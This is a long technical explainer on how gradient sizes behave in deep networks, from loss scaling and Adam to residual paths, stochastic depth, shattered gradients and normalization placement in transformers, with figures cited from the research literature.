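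Multiplying a loss by 1,000 multiplies all its derivatives by 1,000. In the hand-computed network, the loss rises from 0.234 to 234 and the gradient of the first weight from 0.0128 to 12.8. Lowering the learning rate from 0.1 to 0.0001 cancels this change, so the first weight still moves by 0.00128 and every later step is also the same. Both the raw and the relative gradient norms differ by a factor of 1,000 between the two networks, even though the networks learn exactly the same thing.

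Less artificial choices have the same effect. Summing the loss over a batch of 100 examples instead of averaging it makes the gradients 100 times larger. Squared error and cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification, also give gradients of different sizes for the same mistake. These choices don't change the ratio between two layers' gradients as long as both gradients come from the same loss. Methods such as DeInfoReg don't meet this condition because they train parts of a network on separate losses.

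Rescaling the layers can change even the ratio between their gradients. In a ReLU network without biases, multiplying one layer's weights by 10 and dividing the next layer's by 10 leaves the output unchanged. But the first layer's gradient falls to a tenth and the next layer's grows tenfold, so their ratio changes by a factor of 100. In *The exploding gradient problem demystified*, Philipp, Song and Carbonell (2017) proved more generally that for any trainable network, one can construct another that trains equally well and whose Jacobians grow exponentially at any chosen rate, provided each layer's step size is adjusted to match. Exponential growth of the raw gradient therefore does not by itself show that a network is hard to train.

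### What Adam corrects and what it leaves

Adam, an optimizer especially popular for large language models, adjusts the step size of each weight automatically. For every weight, it keeps a running average $\hat m$ of the gradient and a running average $\hat v$ of the squared gradient, and takes the step

$$\Delta w = -\eta\,\frac{\hat m}{\sqrt{\hat v} + \epsilon}.$$

If every gradient of a weight becomes $c$ times as large, both $\hat m$ and $\sqrt{\hat v}$ also become $c$ times as large, so the factor cancels in Adam's update except for the effect of the small constant $\epsilon$. On Adam's first step, all three weights of the hand-computed network move by almost exactly $\eta$, although their gradients differ by up to a factor of 7. Gradients that shrink by a constant factor on the way back to the early layers therefore matter much less under Adam than under plain gradient descent.

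The constant $\epsilon$, usually $10^{-8}$, prevents division by zero but also weakens this correction for very small gradients. A weight with a steady gradient of $10^{-6}$ takes 99% of a full step, one with $10^{-8}$ takes half a step, and one with $10^{-10}$ takes 1%. In the earlier example of twenty layers with a Jacobian of 0.2 each, the signal reaching the first layer had shrunk to about $5 \times 10^{-14}$. A gradient of that size produces 0.0005% of a full step.

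In 16-bit half precision, the smallest positive number is about $6 \times 10^{-8}$, so a gradient well below that becomes zero before Adam can rescale it. Engineers therefore often multiply the loss by a large constant before the backward pass and divide the gradients by it afterward in higher precision.

Adam also cannot separate signal from noise. Suppose a weight's gradient consists of a steady signal plus random noise that is typically 1,000 times larger. The noise then dominates $\sqrt{\hat v}$, and the signal contributes only $\eta/1000$ to an average step. After $T$ steps, the signal has moved the weight by about $T\eta/1000$ and the noise has moved it by about $\sqrt{T}\,\eta$ in a random direction, so the two movements become equal only after about a million steps. If the later layers shrink signal and noise equally, Adam restores the size of both but does not change their ratio.

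Even when Adam equalizes the gradients, layers may change at different speeds relative to their weights. *Analyzing and Improving the Training Dynamics of Diffusion Models* (2023) reports that updates still shrink relative to the weights during training, at rates that differ between layers. The paper proposes resetting every weight vector to a standard length before each step.

Glorot and Bengio had already tried per-weight step sizes in 2010, using estimates of the loss's curvature or of the gradient's variance. On the shapes task, these step sizes improved tanh networks that used the old initialization, but the new initialization improved them more. Combining the two methods improved the networks further.

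### A measure that cancels the scale

Philipp and colleagues propose the gradient scale coefficient, which measures sensitivity in relative terms. For the activations of a layer with $n_\ell$ units, it is

$$\mathrm{GSC}_\ell = \frac{\lVert g_\ell \rVert\, \lVert h_\ell \rVert}{\sqrt{n_\ell}\; E}.$$

This coefficient is the typical percentage change in the loss when the layer's activations change by 1% in a random direction. In the hand-computed network, it is 2 at the output and 0.1 at the first unit. Multiplying the loss by 1,000 doesn't change the coefficient, because the loss and its change grow by the same factor. Rescaling the layers doesn't change it either, because the error signal shrinks by the same factor as the activations grow.

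Raw gradients can vanish in a network that shows no vanishing gradients by this measure. For example, if a ReLU network of constant width without biases starts with weights so small that $\chi$ is below 1, its raw error signal shrinks toward the input, but the coefficient stays stable at every weight scale. Philipp and colleagues found no vanishing gradients by this measure in any design they studied, though several had exploding gradients.

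They measured the coefficient at the input of untrained fully connected networks with 50 layers of 100 units. They also trained 51-layer networks on CIFAR-10. Some of these networks use layer normalization, which rescales each example's activations across the units of a layer. Others use batch normalization, which rescales each unit's activations across the examples in a batch. SELU is an activation function designed to keep the scale of activations steady.

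| Network | Coefficient at the start | Training error, one step size | Training error, a step size per layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tanh | 1.26 | 16.2% | 23.4% |
| ReLU | 1.52 | 19.2% | 31.5% |
| SELU | 6.36 | 1.8% | 0.2% |
| Tanh, layer norm | 72.2 | 17.5% | 1.9% |
| Tanh, batch norm | 93.6 | 23.8% | 12.3% |
| ReLU, batch norm | 5,728 | 76.7% | 34.8% |
| ReLU, batch norm, skip connections | 4.00 | 0.1% | 0.06% |

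Separate step sizes cut the error of the layer-normalized tanh network from 17.5% to 1.9%, so most of its error came from using one step size for layers that needed different ones. The batch-normalized ReLU network also improved but still performed poorly. Philipp and colleagues argue that its gradients are reliable only over very short distances. If the loss were linear, a random change to a layer's weights by a fraction $1/\mathrm{GSC}$ of their length would change the loss by its entire value. At a GSC of 5,728, this limits a useful update to about 0.02% of the weights' length. When they searched for the best step size for each layer, nearly all the resulting updates stayed below this limit. Changing such a layer substantially therefore takes many steps, however its gradient is rescaled.

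A large coefficient also amplifies noise. Batch normalization estimates averages from the current batch, and with 1,000 examples these estimates have a relative error of about 3%. The ReLU network magnified this error several thousandfold. When it was trained on such batches, its classification error stayed above 89%, compared with 90% for guessing. The results in the table therefore come from training on the full data set at every step.

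A small coefficient did not guarantee good training either, since the plain ReLU and tanh networks have the smallest values in the table but fairly high errors. In the ReLU network, different inputs produced increasingly similar activations, and the layers were almost linear from about the 25th on. The tanh units also operated on the nearly straight part of their curve. The coefficient removes the distortion due to scale, but layers that do very little can still produce a stable value. The errors in the table are training errors of fully connected networks, so they don't measure performance on new images.

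### Batch normalization makes early gradients explode

Batch normalization keeps activations at a steady size, but gradients can still grow toward the input. Yang, Pennington and colleagues (2019) derived this result in *A Mean Field Theory of Batch Normalization* for wide, fully connected, untrained networks without skip connections. With ReLU and large batches, the squared gradient norm grows by a factor of 1.467 per layer toward the input, for both error signals and weight gradients. Over 50 layers, the norm itself grows about 14,000-fold.

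A short calculation gives the same factor. After normalization, each unit's weighted sums follow a standard bell curve. On the way back, ReLU passes on half of the squared error signal. On the way forward, its outputs have a mean square of $1/2$ and a mean of $1/\sqrt{2\pi}$, so their variance across the batch is only $1/2 - 1/(2\pi)$, or about 0.341. The next normalization divides by the matching standard deviation, which enlarges the squared error signal by $1/0.341$ on the way back. Together this gives

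$$\frac{1/2}{1/2 - 1/(2\pi)} = \frac{\pi}{\pi - 1} \approx 1.467.$$

The weight variance multiplies both the numerator and the denominator, so it cancels. No choice of initial weight scale can remove this explosion.

In Yang and colleagues' experiments on MNIST, networks deeper than about 50 layers failed to train whatever the batch size. This limit barely changed on CIFAR-10 or with RMSProp, an optimizer that, like Adam, divides each gradient by a running average of its size. The RMSProp result supports Philipp and colleagues' view that rescaling gradients is only a partial cure.

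Networks of 10 to 50 layers trained despite large differences in initial gradient size between layers. In the first update, the early layers' large gradients make their weights very large. With batch normalization, doubling a layer's weights leaves the output unchanged and halves the gradient. After this one update, gradients were similar in size through much of the network. In very deep networks, gradients that had exploded toward the input before the update vanished toward it afterward, so severely that the lowest layers barely changed for the rest of training.

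### How the layers' learning speeds align

Ali Mehmeti-Göpel (2024), in *On the Loss Landscape of Deep Neural Networks*, a doctoral thesis at the University of Mainz, turned this self-correction into a model. It tracks the relative gradient norm, which the thesis calls the effective learning rate. In a normalized layer, only the direction of the weights matters, so the gradient has no component along the weights and each update is at right angles to them. By Pythagoras' theorem, the squared length of the weights grows by the squared length of the update. If the gradient is $c/\lVert W \rVert$ for some constant $c$, then

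$$\lVert W_{t+1} \rVert^2 = \lVert W_t \rVert^2 + \frac{\eta^2 c^2}{\lVert W_t \rVert^2}, \qquad \text{effective learning rate} = \frac{c}{\lVert W_t \rVert^2}.$$

A layer with a large $c$ learns fast at first, but its weights also grow fast, which slows its learning. For small steps, the effective learning rate after $t$ steps approaches $1/\sqrt{2\eta^2 t}$. This does not depend on $c$, so all layers end up learning at the same speed.

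Large steps can overshoot. The table applies the formula to two layers whose weights each start with a squared length of 2. The late layer has $c = 1$ and the early layer has $c = 1{,}000$.

| Learning rate of the first step | Effective rate, late layer | Effective rate, early layer |
|---|---|---|
| Before the step | 0.5 | 500 |
| 0.01 | 0.5 | 19 |
| 0.063 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.63 | 0.45 | 0.005 |

At a learning rate of 0.063, the early and late layers have the same speed after one step. At ten times that rate, the early layer is about 90 times slower than the late one, although its gradient started a thousand times larger. Yang and colleagues observed the same reversal. In real training, overshooting begins at lower rates than the model predicts, because the gradients also shrink as the network learns.

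Ali Mehmeti-Göpel tested the practical effect on ImageNet with a 101-layer convolutional network without skip connections. Trained directly, it reached an accuracy of 8.5%. Nine initial steps with learning rates chosen to align the layers raised this to 41.8%, and forcing the same effective learning rate on every layer throughout training raised it to 48.0%. Unequal effective learning rates therefore seem to explain much of the failure, but equalizing them still left accuracy far below the roughly 73% that the same network reached with skip connections.

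Weight decay shrinks all weights slightly at every step, and this shrinkage eventually balances the growth. With decay strength $\lambda$, the two balance when $2\eta\lambda\lVert W\rVert^2 = \eta^2\lVert \partial E/\partial W\rVert^2$. Each step then changes the weights by a fraction $\sqrt{2\eta\lambda}$ of their length, regardless of the gradient's size, as *Spherical Motion Dynamics* (2020) discusses. According to *Reconciling Modern Deep Learning with Traditional Optimization Analyses* (2020), the starting scale matters only for on the order of $1/(\eta\lambda)$ steps. At a learning rate of 0.1 and a decay of 0.0001, that is 100,000 steps, long enough to affect much of training.

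Normalization layers thus act partly like an adaptive optimizer. *Noether's Learning Dynamics* (2021) derives an effective learning rate with the same mathematical form as in RMSProp. There is also evidence that relative step size affects the loss. In the language-model experiments of *Your LR Schedule May Not Be Principled* (2026), runs with very different weight norms had nearly the same loss curve when the ratio of learning rate to weight norm matched in every block at every step.

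The alignment proof requires that the scale of a layer's weights has no effect on the output. This condition usually fails for some of the attention weights in transformers, the networks behind current language models. The proof also assumes plain gradient descent, without momentum or Adam.

### What a sound comparison reports

A comparison of gradient sizes can support a claim about learning if it includes the following:

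- The same loss for both networks, or a relative measure in which the scale of the loss cancels, such as each layer's norm divided by that of the last layer.
- Measurements at several points in training, including some after the first few updates.
- Several random seeds, especially for narrow networks, where one draw of the weights can be far from typical. Yang and colleagues averaged their simulated profiles over 200 networks.
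- The optimizer and its settings, and preferably the size of the actual weight updates.
- A test of whether the early layers learned anything useful. One can freeze them at their random starting values, train the rest and see how much accuracy drops. Philipp and colleagues instead simplified the lower layers of trained networks, removing the effects of several layers changing together. They could reduce their layer-normalized tanh network from 51 layers to 15 in this way, and it still had a much lower training error than the full batch-normalized networks without skip connections. Gradient norms alone would not have revealed this, nor do they show the effective rank of the error signals.

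## Skip connections as short routes through a deep network

A skip connection adds a layer's input to its output, so activations can bypass the layer unchanged in the forward pass and gradients can do the same in the backward pass. Two designs from 2015, the highway network and the residual network, used skip connections to make networks of a hundred layers or more trainable with ordinary gradient descent. Transformers still use residual connections.

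### Highway networks

Srivastava, Greff and Schmidhuber (2015), in *Highway Networks*, let each layer mix its new activations with its old ones. If $H(x)$ is what an ordinary layer would output for the input $x$, the highway layer outputs

$$y = T(x) \odot H(x) + (1 - T(x)) \odot x,$$

where $\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. The transform gate $T(x)$ is a small sigmoid layer with its own weights and biases, so its entries lie between 0 and 1. With the gate at 0, the layer copies its input and its Jacobian is the identity matrix $I$, which leaves the error signal unchanged. With the gate at 1, it is an ordinary layer.

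A sigmoid never quite reaches 0, so the copying route always loses some signal, and the gates' starting bias determines how much it loses at first. With a bias of −2, a gate opens to about 0.12, and the copying route passes on 88% of the signal per layer, or 0.2% over 50 layers. With a bias of −4, the gate opens to only 0.018, and 40% of the signal remains after 50 layers. Srivastava and colleagues tried starting values between −1 and −10.

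A fuller study, *Training Very Deep Networks* (Srivastava, Greff and Schmidhuber, 2015), compared highway and plain networks of up to 100 layers on MNIST, with 100 random choices of learning rate and other settings for each kind. The plain networks started from weights that preserve the size of the signal, but still trained much worse at 50 and 100 layers than at 10 and 20. At 100 layers, the highway network's training loss was more than 100 times lower than the plain network's, but no lower than that of the 10- and 20-layer networks.

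They then closed the gates of one layer at a time in trained 50-layer highway networks. On MNIST, about 60% of the layers contributed almost nothing. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 categories of photographs, closing any of the first 40 or so layers noticeably raised the error. The highway design therefore lets a network leave layers idle when the task is easy.

### Residual networks and the degradation problem

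He, Zhang and colleagues (2015), in *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition*, dropped the gates. A residual block contains two or three ordinary layers, which together compute a function $F_\ell$, and adds its input to the result:

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + F_\ell(h_{\ell-1}).$$

Here $\ell$ counts blocks. The skip connection has no weights, so a residual network can have the same number of parameters as its plain counterpart.

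The design was a response to what He and colleagues called the degradation problem. On ImageNet, a plain network with 34 layers misclassified 28.54% of the validation images, compared with 27.94% for one with 18 layers. Overfitting could not explain this, because the deeper network also had the higher training error. The deeper network could in principle have matched the shallower one by copying its layers and having the extra layers pass their input along unchanged, but gradient descent did not find such a solution. A residual block makes it easy to pass the input along unchanged, since it does so when the weights of $F_\ell$ are zero.

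With skip connections, the 34-layer network's error fell to 25.03%. The 18-layer network learned faster at first, but its error hardly changed, at 27.88%. On CIFAR-10, the error of residual networks fell from 8.75% with 20 layers to 6.43% with 110, while the error of a plain 110-layer network stayed above 60%.

### Eight paths through three blocks

Write $J_\ell$ for the Jacobian of the layers inside block $\ell$. Differentiating the block's formula gives $I + J_\ell$ for the block as a whole, so the error signal moves back one block by

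$$g_{\ell-1} = (I + J_\ell^\top)\, g_\ell = g_\ell + J_\ell^\top g_\ell.$$

The first term travels along the skip connection and the second through the layers. In a network of three blocks, the signal at the input is $(I + J_1^\top)(I + J_2^\top)(I + J_3^\top)\,g_3$. Multiplying out the brackets gives eight terms:

$$g_0 = \underbrace{g_3}_{\text{no blocks}} + \underbrace{J_1^\top g_3 + J_2^\top g_3 + J_3^\top g_3}_{\text{one block}} + \underbrace{J_1^\top J_2^\top g_3 + J_1^\top J_3^\top g_3 + J_2^\top J_3^\top g_3}_{\text{two blocks}} + \underbrace{J_1^\top J_2^\top J_3^\top g_3}_{\text{three blocks}}.$$

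Each term is one gradient path, and a plain network would have only the last one. With $n$ blocks there are $2^n$ paths. If we define a path's length as the number of blocks whose layers it goes through, then $\binom{n}{k}$ paths have length $k$.

If every Jacobian is the number 0.2, the eight terms add up to $1 + 0.6 + 0.12 + 0.008 = 1.728$, whereas the plain network passes on only 0.008. Over nineteen blocks, the factor is $5 \times 10^{-14}$ for the plain network and $1.2^{19}$, or about 32, for the residual network, so skip connections can replace shrinking with growth. The growth is milder if the Jacobians have random signs, because the average squared signal then rises by only 4% per block and roughly doubles over nineteen blocks.

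The direct path works only if nothing on it rescales the signal. He, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Identity Mappings in Deep Residual Networks*, modified the skip connections of a 110-layer residual network with 54 blocks and measured its error on CIFAR-10:

| Skip connection | Layers inside the block | Test error |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | Unchanged | 6.61% |
| Multiplied by 0.5 | Unchanged | Above 20% |
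| Multiplied by 0.5 | Multiplied by 0.5 | 12.35% |
| Gate that starts at about 0.5 | Unchanged | 12.86% |
| Gate that starts close to 1 | Unchanged | 6.91% |
| Learned linear map (1×1 convolution) | Unchanged | 12.22% |

Halving the signal at 54 blocks leaves about $6 \times 10^{-17}$ of it on the direct path. The gates and learned maps could have nearly copied the input, so these networks could represent nearly everything the original could. But their training error was higher, which suggests an optimization problem. Moving the activation function from the skip route into the block cut the 110-layer network's error to 6.37%, and a 1,001-layer network of this kind reached 4.62%.

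The expansion into paths is exact for gradients because matrix products distribute over sums. The forward pass does not split this way, because the second block computes $F_2(h_0 + F_1(h_0))$, which generally differs from $F_2(h_0) + F_2(F_1(h_0))$ when $F_2$ is nonlinear. Each Jacobian also depends on activations that all the earlier blocks helped to produce, so the paths are parts of one gradient rather than separate small networks.

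### Which paths carry the gradient

A 110-layer residual network with 54 blocks has about $2 \times 10^{16}$ paths, and more than 95% of them go through the inner layers of 19 to 35 blocks. Veit, Wilber and Belongie (2016), in *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks*, measured how much gradient the paths of each length carry. They trained such a network on CIFAR-10, passed a batch of images forward through the whole network and picked $k$ blocks at random. In the backward pass, they sent the error signal only through the inner layers of those $k$ blocks and only through the skip connections of the others, so the signal that reached the input was the gradient of a single path of length $k$. They took 1,000 such measurements for each length.

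The gradient norm of a path fell roughly exponentially with its length, as in a plain network. Veit and colleagues multiplied the typical norm at each length by the number of paths of that length. Almost all of the total came from paths through 5 to 17 blocks (10 to 34 layers), which make up only 0.45% of all paths. There are far more longer paths, but their gradients are too small to add much to the total.

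A simple model reproduces this range. If each block passes on a quarter of the signal, paths of length $k$ contribute in proportion to $\binom{54}{k}(1/4)^k$. This is a binomial distribution with a mean of 10.8 blocks, and about 97% of it lies between 5 and 17.

Multiplying gradient norms by the number of paths assumes that the gradients of all these paths point the same way. If their directions are unrelated, they mostly cancel, and the total grows only with the square root of the number of paths. Shorter paths then matter even more, and in the simple model most of the squared gradient would come from paths of about three blocks. In *Transforming Rank*, Everett (2026) uses this square-root rule for untrained residual networks and also finds that short paths dominate in networks of 48 blocks. The exact range that Veit and colleagues report is therefore uncertain, but short paths dominate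 under either assumption.

### Deleting blocks and training only the short paths

Veit and colleagues also deleted blocks from the trained network, leaving only their skip connections. Deleting any one block barely changed the error, except for the few blocks that reduce the resolution of the image. Deleting any one layer from a plain 15-layer network raised its error to chance level. Deleting ten of the residual network's 54 blocks raised its error from 6% to about 20%. Its error also rose gradually as they shuffled more of the blocks.

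"Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks" compares this behavior to that of an ensemble, a group of models whose predictions are averaged. An ensemble's accuracy declines smoothly as models are removed. Deleting ten blocks from the network leaves 34% of the paths of length 5, 8% of those of length 11 and 1.5% of those of length 17. By this count, the network lost most of its important paths but still classified about 80% of the images correctly.

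Greff, Srivastava and Schmidhuber (2016) propose instead, in *Highway and Residual Networks learn Unrolled Iterative Estimation*, that successive layers refine their estimates of the same features. Deleting a block would then leave a slightly rougher estimate, so the deletion results fit this account too. Those results concern the forward pass of a trained network, so they are only indirect evidence about gradients.

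Retraining gives more direct evidence. Veit and colleagues trained a new network using 23 randomly chosen blocks for each batch and bypassing the other 31, so path lengths centered on 11.5. Its error was 5.96%, compared with 6.10% for the normally trained network, but the difference was not statistically significant. Training this network evidently did not require long paths. However, bypassing blocks also shortens the forward pass and can reduce overfitting, which might have offset some of the harm from losing the gradient through long paths.

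Fagnou, Caillon and colleagues (2025), in *Accelerated Training through Iterative Gradient Propagation Along the Residual Path*, avoid this complication. Their method runs the full forward pass but computes only the part of the gradient that flows through at most $k$ blocks. They tested it on a 110-layer residual network, small transformers and other models, and report that a few blocks were enough to approximate the exact gradient with little loss of performance.

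A much shallower network can provide part of the benefit of a 110-layer residual network. *Multi-Residual Networks* (2016) puts several sets of layers side by side in each block. Its 14-layer network with ten sets per block had an error of 6.42% on CIFAR-10, about the same as two versions of the 110-layer network with the same number of parameters (6.37% and 6.61%). An 8-layer version did worse, at 7.37%, so some depth was still useful.

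### Dropping blocks at random

Stochastic depth shortens a network during training. For every batch, Huang, Sun and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Networks with Stochastic Depth*, drop a random selection of blocks and keep only their skip connections. The probability of dropping a block rises steadily from almost zero near the input to one half at the output. A network of 54 blocks trains with about 40 on average, which cuts training time by a quarter. At test time the network uses all 54 blocks and scales each one's contribution by the probability that it was kept during training.

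Huang and colleagues recorded the mean absolute gradient in the first convolutional layer of the first block on CIFAR-10. It was larger with stochastic depth throughout training, especially after each scheduled cut in the learning rate. Test errors fell on most data sets:

| Data set and depth | All blocks in every step | Stochastic depth |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 110 layers | 6.41% | 5.25% |
| CIFAR-10, 1,202 layers | 6.67% | 4.91% |
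| CIFAR-100, 110 layers | 27.76% (27.22% in the paper's text) | 24.98% |
| House numbers (SVHN), 152 layers | 1.80% | 1.75% |
| ImageNet, 152 layers | 21.78% | 21.98% |

Huang and colleagues attribute the improvement to both stronger gradients and an ensemble effect, but the evidence that the gradients contributed is weak. A network with missing blocks probably fits its training images less well, so the error signal at its output is larger, and this alone would enlarge the gradient in the first layer. Comparing the first layer's gradient with the last layer's would have helped to show whether the increase came from shorter paths or from the larger error signal.

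The 1,202-layer result is also evidence against the gradient explanation. Kaiming He and colleagues had already trained a residual network of this depth without stochastic depth, reaching a training error below 0.1% but a test error of 7.93%. Since the network could already fit its training data, stochastic depth probably helped by reducing overfitting. That would also explain why it brought no gain on the much larger ImageNet.

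### Gradients that stop resembling each other

He et al. doubted that vanishing gradients caused the degradation problem, because their plain networks used batch normalization and they had checked that the gradients had "healthy norms". Training for three times as many steps did not remove the problem. They conjectured that deep plain networks converge exponentially slowly, but did not explain why.

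Healthy gradient norms rule out vanishing gradients, but the norms can still differ greatly between layers. Ali Mehmeti-Göpel equalized the layers' effective learning rates, but this closed only part of the gap to a network with skip connections, so something besides the size of the gradients must account for the rest.

In *The Shattered Gradients Problem*, Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues (2017) tested whether similar inputs produce similar gradients. They built random ReLU networks with one input, one output and 200 units per layer, and computed the derivative of the output at 256 evenly spaced inputs between −2 and 2. With one hidden layer, neighboring inputs had similar derivatives. With 24 layers, the derivatives looked like white noise, in which each value is unrelated to the next.

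The rate of this loss follows from counting active units. Suppose that half the units in each layer are active for any one input and a quarter are active for both of two inputs, as if each unit were active at random, independently for each input. This held on average in networks with batch normalization. With $N$ units per layer and weight variance $2/N$, a plain layer multiplies the average squared gradient by $N \times \tfrac{2}{N} \times \tfrac12 = 1$. Only units active for both inputs contribute to the average product of their gradients, so a layer multiplies that product by $N \times \tfrac{2}{N} \times \tfrac14 = \tfrac12$. The correlation between the two gradients therefore halves at every layer, while their size stays constant.

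A skip connection adds 1 to both factors, which makes them $2$ and $\tfrac32$. The correlation is then multiplied by $\tfrac34$ at each block, so it still decays exponentially. Batch normalization inside the blocks slows the decay much more. The variance of the activations on the skip route grows in proportion to the number of blocks, and normalization divides each block's input by the corresponding standard deviation. At block $\ell$, the factors become about $1 + \tfrac{1}{\ell}$ and $1 + \tfrac{1}{2\ell}$. Over $L$ blocks their products grow like $L$ and $\sqrt{L}$, so the correlation falls only as $1/\sqrt{L}$.

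| Layers or blocks | Plain, $(1/2)^L$ | Skip connections only, $(3/4)^L$ | Skip connections and batch normalization, about $1/\sqrt{L}$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.001 | 0.06 | 0.32 |
| 50 | $9 \times 10^{-16}$ | $6 \times 10^{-7}$ | 0.14 |
| 100 | $8 \times 10^{-31}$ | $3 \times 10^{-13}$ | 0.10 |

Gradients can be shattered even when their norm looks healthy. The average of 256 unrelated gradients of equal length is still one sixteenth as long as each of them, but its direction is mostly noise. In convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, Balduzzi and colleagues found that the average gradient of a batch, relative to its spread, shrank much faster with depth in networks without skip connections than in networks that had them. Their theory covers only untrained networks, and they expect shattering to lessen during training.

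To test whether shattering harms learning, they built plain networks that start without it. Each layer outputs both the positive and the negative part of its weighted sums, and the next layer initially gives the two parts opposite weights. The parts then recombine into the original sums, so the network is linear at first and has the same gradient for every input. The layers become nonlinear as soon as training changes the weights. On CIFAR-10, these networks performed about as well as residual networks at depths up to 198 layers. An ordinary plain ReLU network of that depth did worse than a linear classifier, which has 40% accuracy.

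A network of this depth can therefore be trained without short paths. However, the new networks also started with orthogonal weights, and Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli had already shown that linear networks of any depth can learn from such weights. The weights may account for part of the success, so the experiment does not show that shattering was the whole problem.

Everett points to a related loss that occurs even for a single input. A product of many Jacobians confines error signals to fewer and fewer directions, so different errors at the output produce nearly the same signal near the input. Everett measures this with the effective rank of the product, which equals the layer width if all singular values are equal and approaches 1 if one dominates. In untrained networks with a skip connection only at every fourth block, the rank fell between skip connections and recovered at each one.

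A high effective rank is desirable for the Jacobian, but Balduzzi and colleagues measured the rank among the gradients of different examples, where a high value indicates shattering. Scaling down the layers inside the blocks preserves more of the Jacobian's rank, as does placing the normalization layers suitably. But scaling down the layers also shifts the gradient toward even shorter paths, and Everett warns that the layers may then act more like separate additions than successive steps of one computation.

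### One loss at the end of every path

All the paths in the expansion start from the same error signal, the derivative of the final loss with respect to the network's last activations. Even if only the direct path remained, each block would receive a signal that depends on the network's output and how that output should change, but leaves out how later blocks respond to a change in the block's own output. Paths through one later block account for part of that response, and longer paths account for the rest. Dropping the long paths makes the gradient less exact, but every layer still trains on the final loss.

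The success of residual networks is evidence that short gradient paths can help when one global loss trains every layer. This evidence does not cover blocks that receive no gradient from that loss, because their short paths start from a different error signal.

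## Where gradients shrink in today's transformers

Every layer of a transformer has skip connections, which should give gradients a direct route to the early layers. How much the gradients shrink along that route depends on where the model applies normalization. The original 2017 design normalizes the skip route itself, which shrinks the gradients at every layer. Most current language models do not normalize the skip route. Their early layers receive large gradients, but their last layers often change the result very little.

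### Two places for the normalization

A transformer represents a text as a list of vectors, one for each token (a word or part of a word). Each layer has an attention sublayer, which moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward sublayer, a small ordinary network that processes each token separately. *Controllable AI* (Amo Alonso and Pavone, 2026) describes the attention sublayer's output for each token as a weighted average over the tokens the model can see, which in a language model are that token and the earlier ones.

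Let $h_{k-1}$ be a token's vector before sublayer $k$, $F_k$ the function that the sublayer computes, and $N$ a normalization that divides a vector by the root mean square of its entries. The two common designs are

$$\text{post-norm:}\quad h_k = N\big(h_{k-1} + F_k(h_{k-1})\big), \qquad\qquad \text{pre-norm:}\quad h_k = h_{k-1} + F_k\big(N(h_{k-1})\big).$$

Post-norm, the original design, normalizes the sum, which includes the skip connection. Pre-norm normalizes only what enters the sublayer.

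Suppose that $h_{k-1}$ and $F_k(h_{k-1})$ each have variance 1 and are uncorrelated. Their sum has variance 2, so post-norm divides it by $\sqrt2$. The backward pass divides the error signal by the same number. It also removes the part of the signal that points along the normalized vector, but this is only one direction among hundreds or thousands. With $J_k$ for the Jacobian of $F_k$,

$$g_{k-1} \approx \frac{1}{\sqrt2}\,\big(g_k + J_k^\top g_k\big).$$

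The signal on the skip path therefore shrinks by a factor of $\sqrt2$ at each sublayer and by half at each layer. After 24 layers, $2^{-24}$ of it is left, or about 6 parts in 100 million. Chen and Wei (*Post-LayerNorm Is Back*, 2026) derive the same rate and consider it the main reason deep post-norm models fail.

In a pre-norm network, the normalization affects only the signal that passes through the sublayer. If $r_k$ is the root mean square of the sublayer's input,

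$$g_{k-1} \approx g_k + \frac{1}{r_k}\,J_k^\top g_k.$$

The first term reaches the bottom of the network undamped, however many layers there are.

In a post-norm network, the sublayers also pass gradient back, which can offset the halving. If $J_k^\top g_k$ is as long as $g_k$ and unrelated to it in direction, their sum is $\sqrt2$ times as long as $g_k$, and the division restores the original length. The size of the gradients in early layers therefore depends on how much gradient the sublayers pass back.

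### Gradients measured in a looped language model

Looped language models save parameters by running the same stack of layers several times. In *Closing the Loop*, Marchenko, Bezrukov and colleagues (2026) compared normalization schemes in a 1.4-billion-parameter model that runs a 24-layer stack four times, so each token passes through 96 layers. They trained every version for 19,000 steps on batches of 500,000 tokens and recorded the norm of each layer's weight gradient separately for each pass.

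At the second pass, layers 0 to 22 of the post-norm model received gradients 5 to 16 orders of magnitude smaller than those of layer 23, the last layer. In the pre-norm model, the gradient norm varied only about eightfold across layers, falling from the first to the last. The post-norm model's loss stayed at 7.37, while a pre-norm model that also had no extra normalization before its output reached 2.11. Adding this normalization lowered the pre-norm loss to 2.03.

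In the post-norm network, the measured gradient was at least 100,000 times smaller at layer 22 than at layer 23, the last layer. Steady halving would leave layer 22 with half the gradient of layer 23, and layer 0 with about a ten-millionth. The damping on the skip path therefore cannot explain the measured profile, and something more drastic must have happened in this network.

Marchenko and colleagues also tried ten times as much warmup, the initial phase in which the learning rate rises gradually, and batches four times as large, but neither made a difference. Shortening the gradient path by running the stack only one, two or three times did prevent the failure. The resulting losses, between 2.66 and 2.82, were still clearly worse than the pre-norm model's, perhaps partly because fewer passes also mean less computation.

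Pre-norm can also cause problems in looped models, because nothing limits the size of the activations as passes accumulate. In *Fixed-Point Reasoners*, Movahedi, Milovanović and colleagues (2026) tested small looped models on a task of tracking a changing state through a sequence. More passes did not help the post-norm model handle longer sequences, and the pre-norm model diverged at greater depth. Scaling down both the skip connection and the sublayer's output kept the pre-norm activations bounded, and that version continued to improve with more passes.

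### How a 48-layer post-norm model collapses

In *Why Post-Norm Transformers Collapse* (2026), Wang, Han and colleagues offer a likely explanation for the abrupt drop. They trained post-norm language models with 48 layers and 180 million parameters. Training was stable for all 40,000 steps at a peak learning rate of 0.0006, but at 0.0008 the model collapsed at about step 2,644. The loss rose sharply, and the vectors of different tokens in the last layer became nearly identical.

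The first part of their explanation is about the forward pass at initialization. An untrained attention sublayer gives roughly equal weight to all the tokens it can see, so its output for each token is close to an average over the text so far. Neighboring tokens have nearly the same average, so adding it to their vectors makes the vectors more alike with each layer. When Wang, Han and colleagues subtracted this averaging component from the attention weights, most of the increase in similarity disappeared. Similarity grows more slowly in pre-norm networks because each attention output is added to a growing sum and so makes up a smaller share of it.

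The second part concerns the backward pass. Once the tokens are nearly identical, weight updates enlarge the vectors that enter each normalization. Normalization divides by the size of these vectors, so it now shrinks the error signal by a factor of much more than $\sqrt2$. The sublayers also returned more signal, but in most layers not enough to compensate. Between steps 2,640 and 2,650, gradients in the early layers fell by orders of magnitude, while those in the later layers changed much less. The early layers then received too little gradient to make the tokens distinct again.

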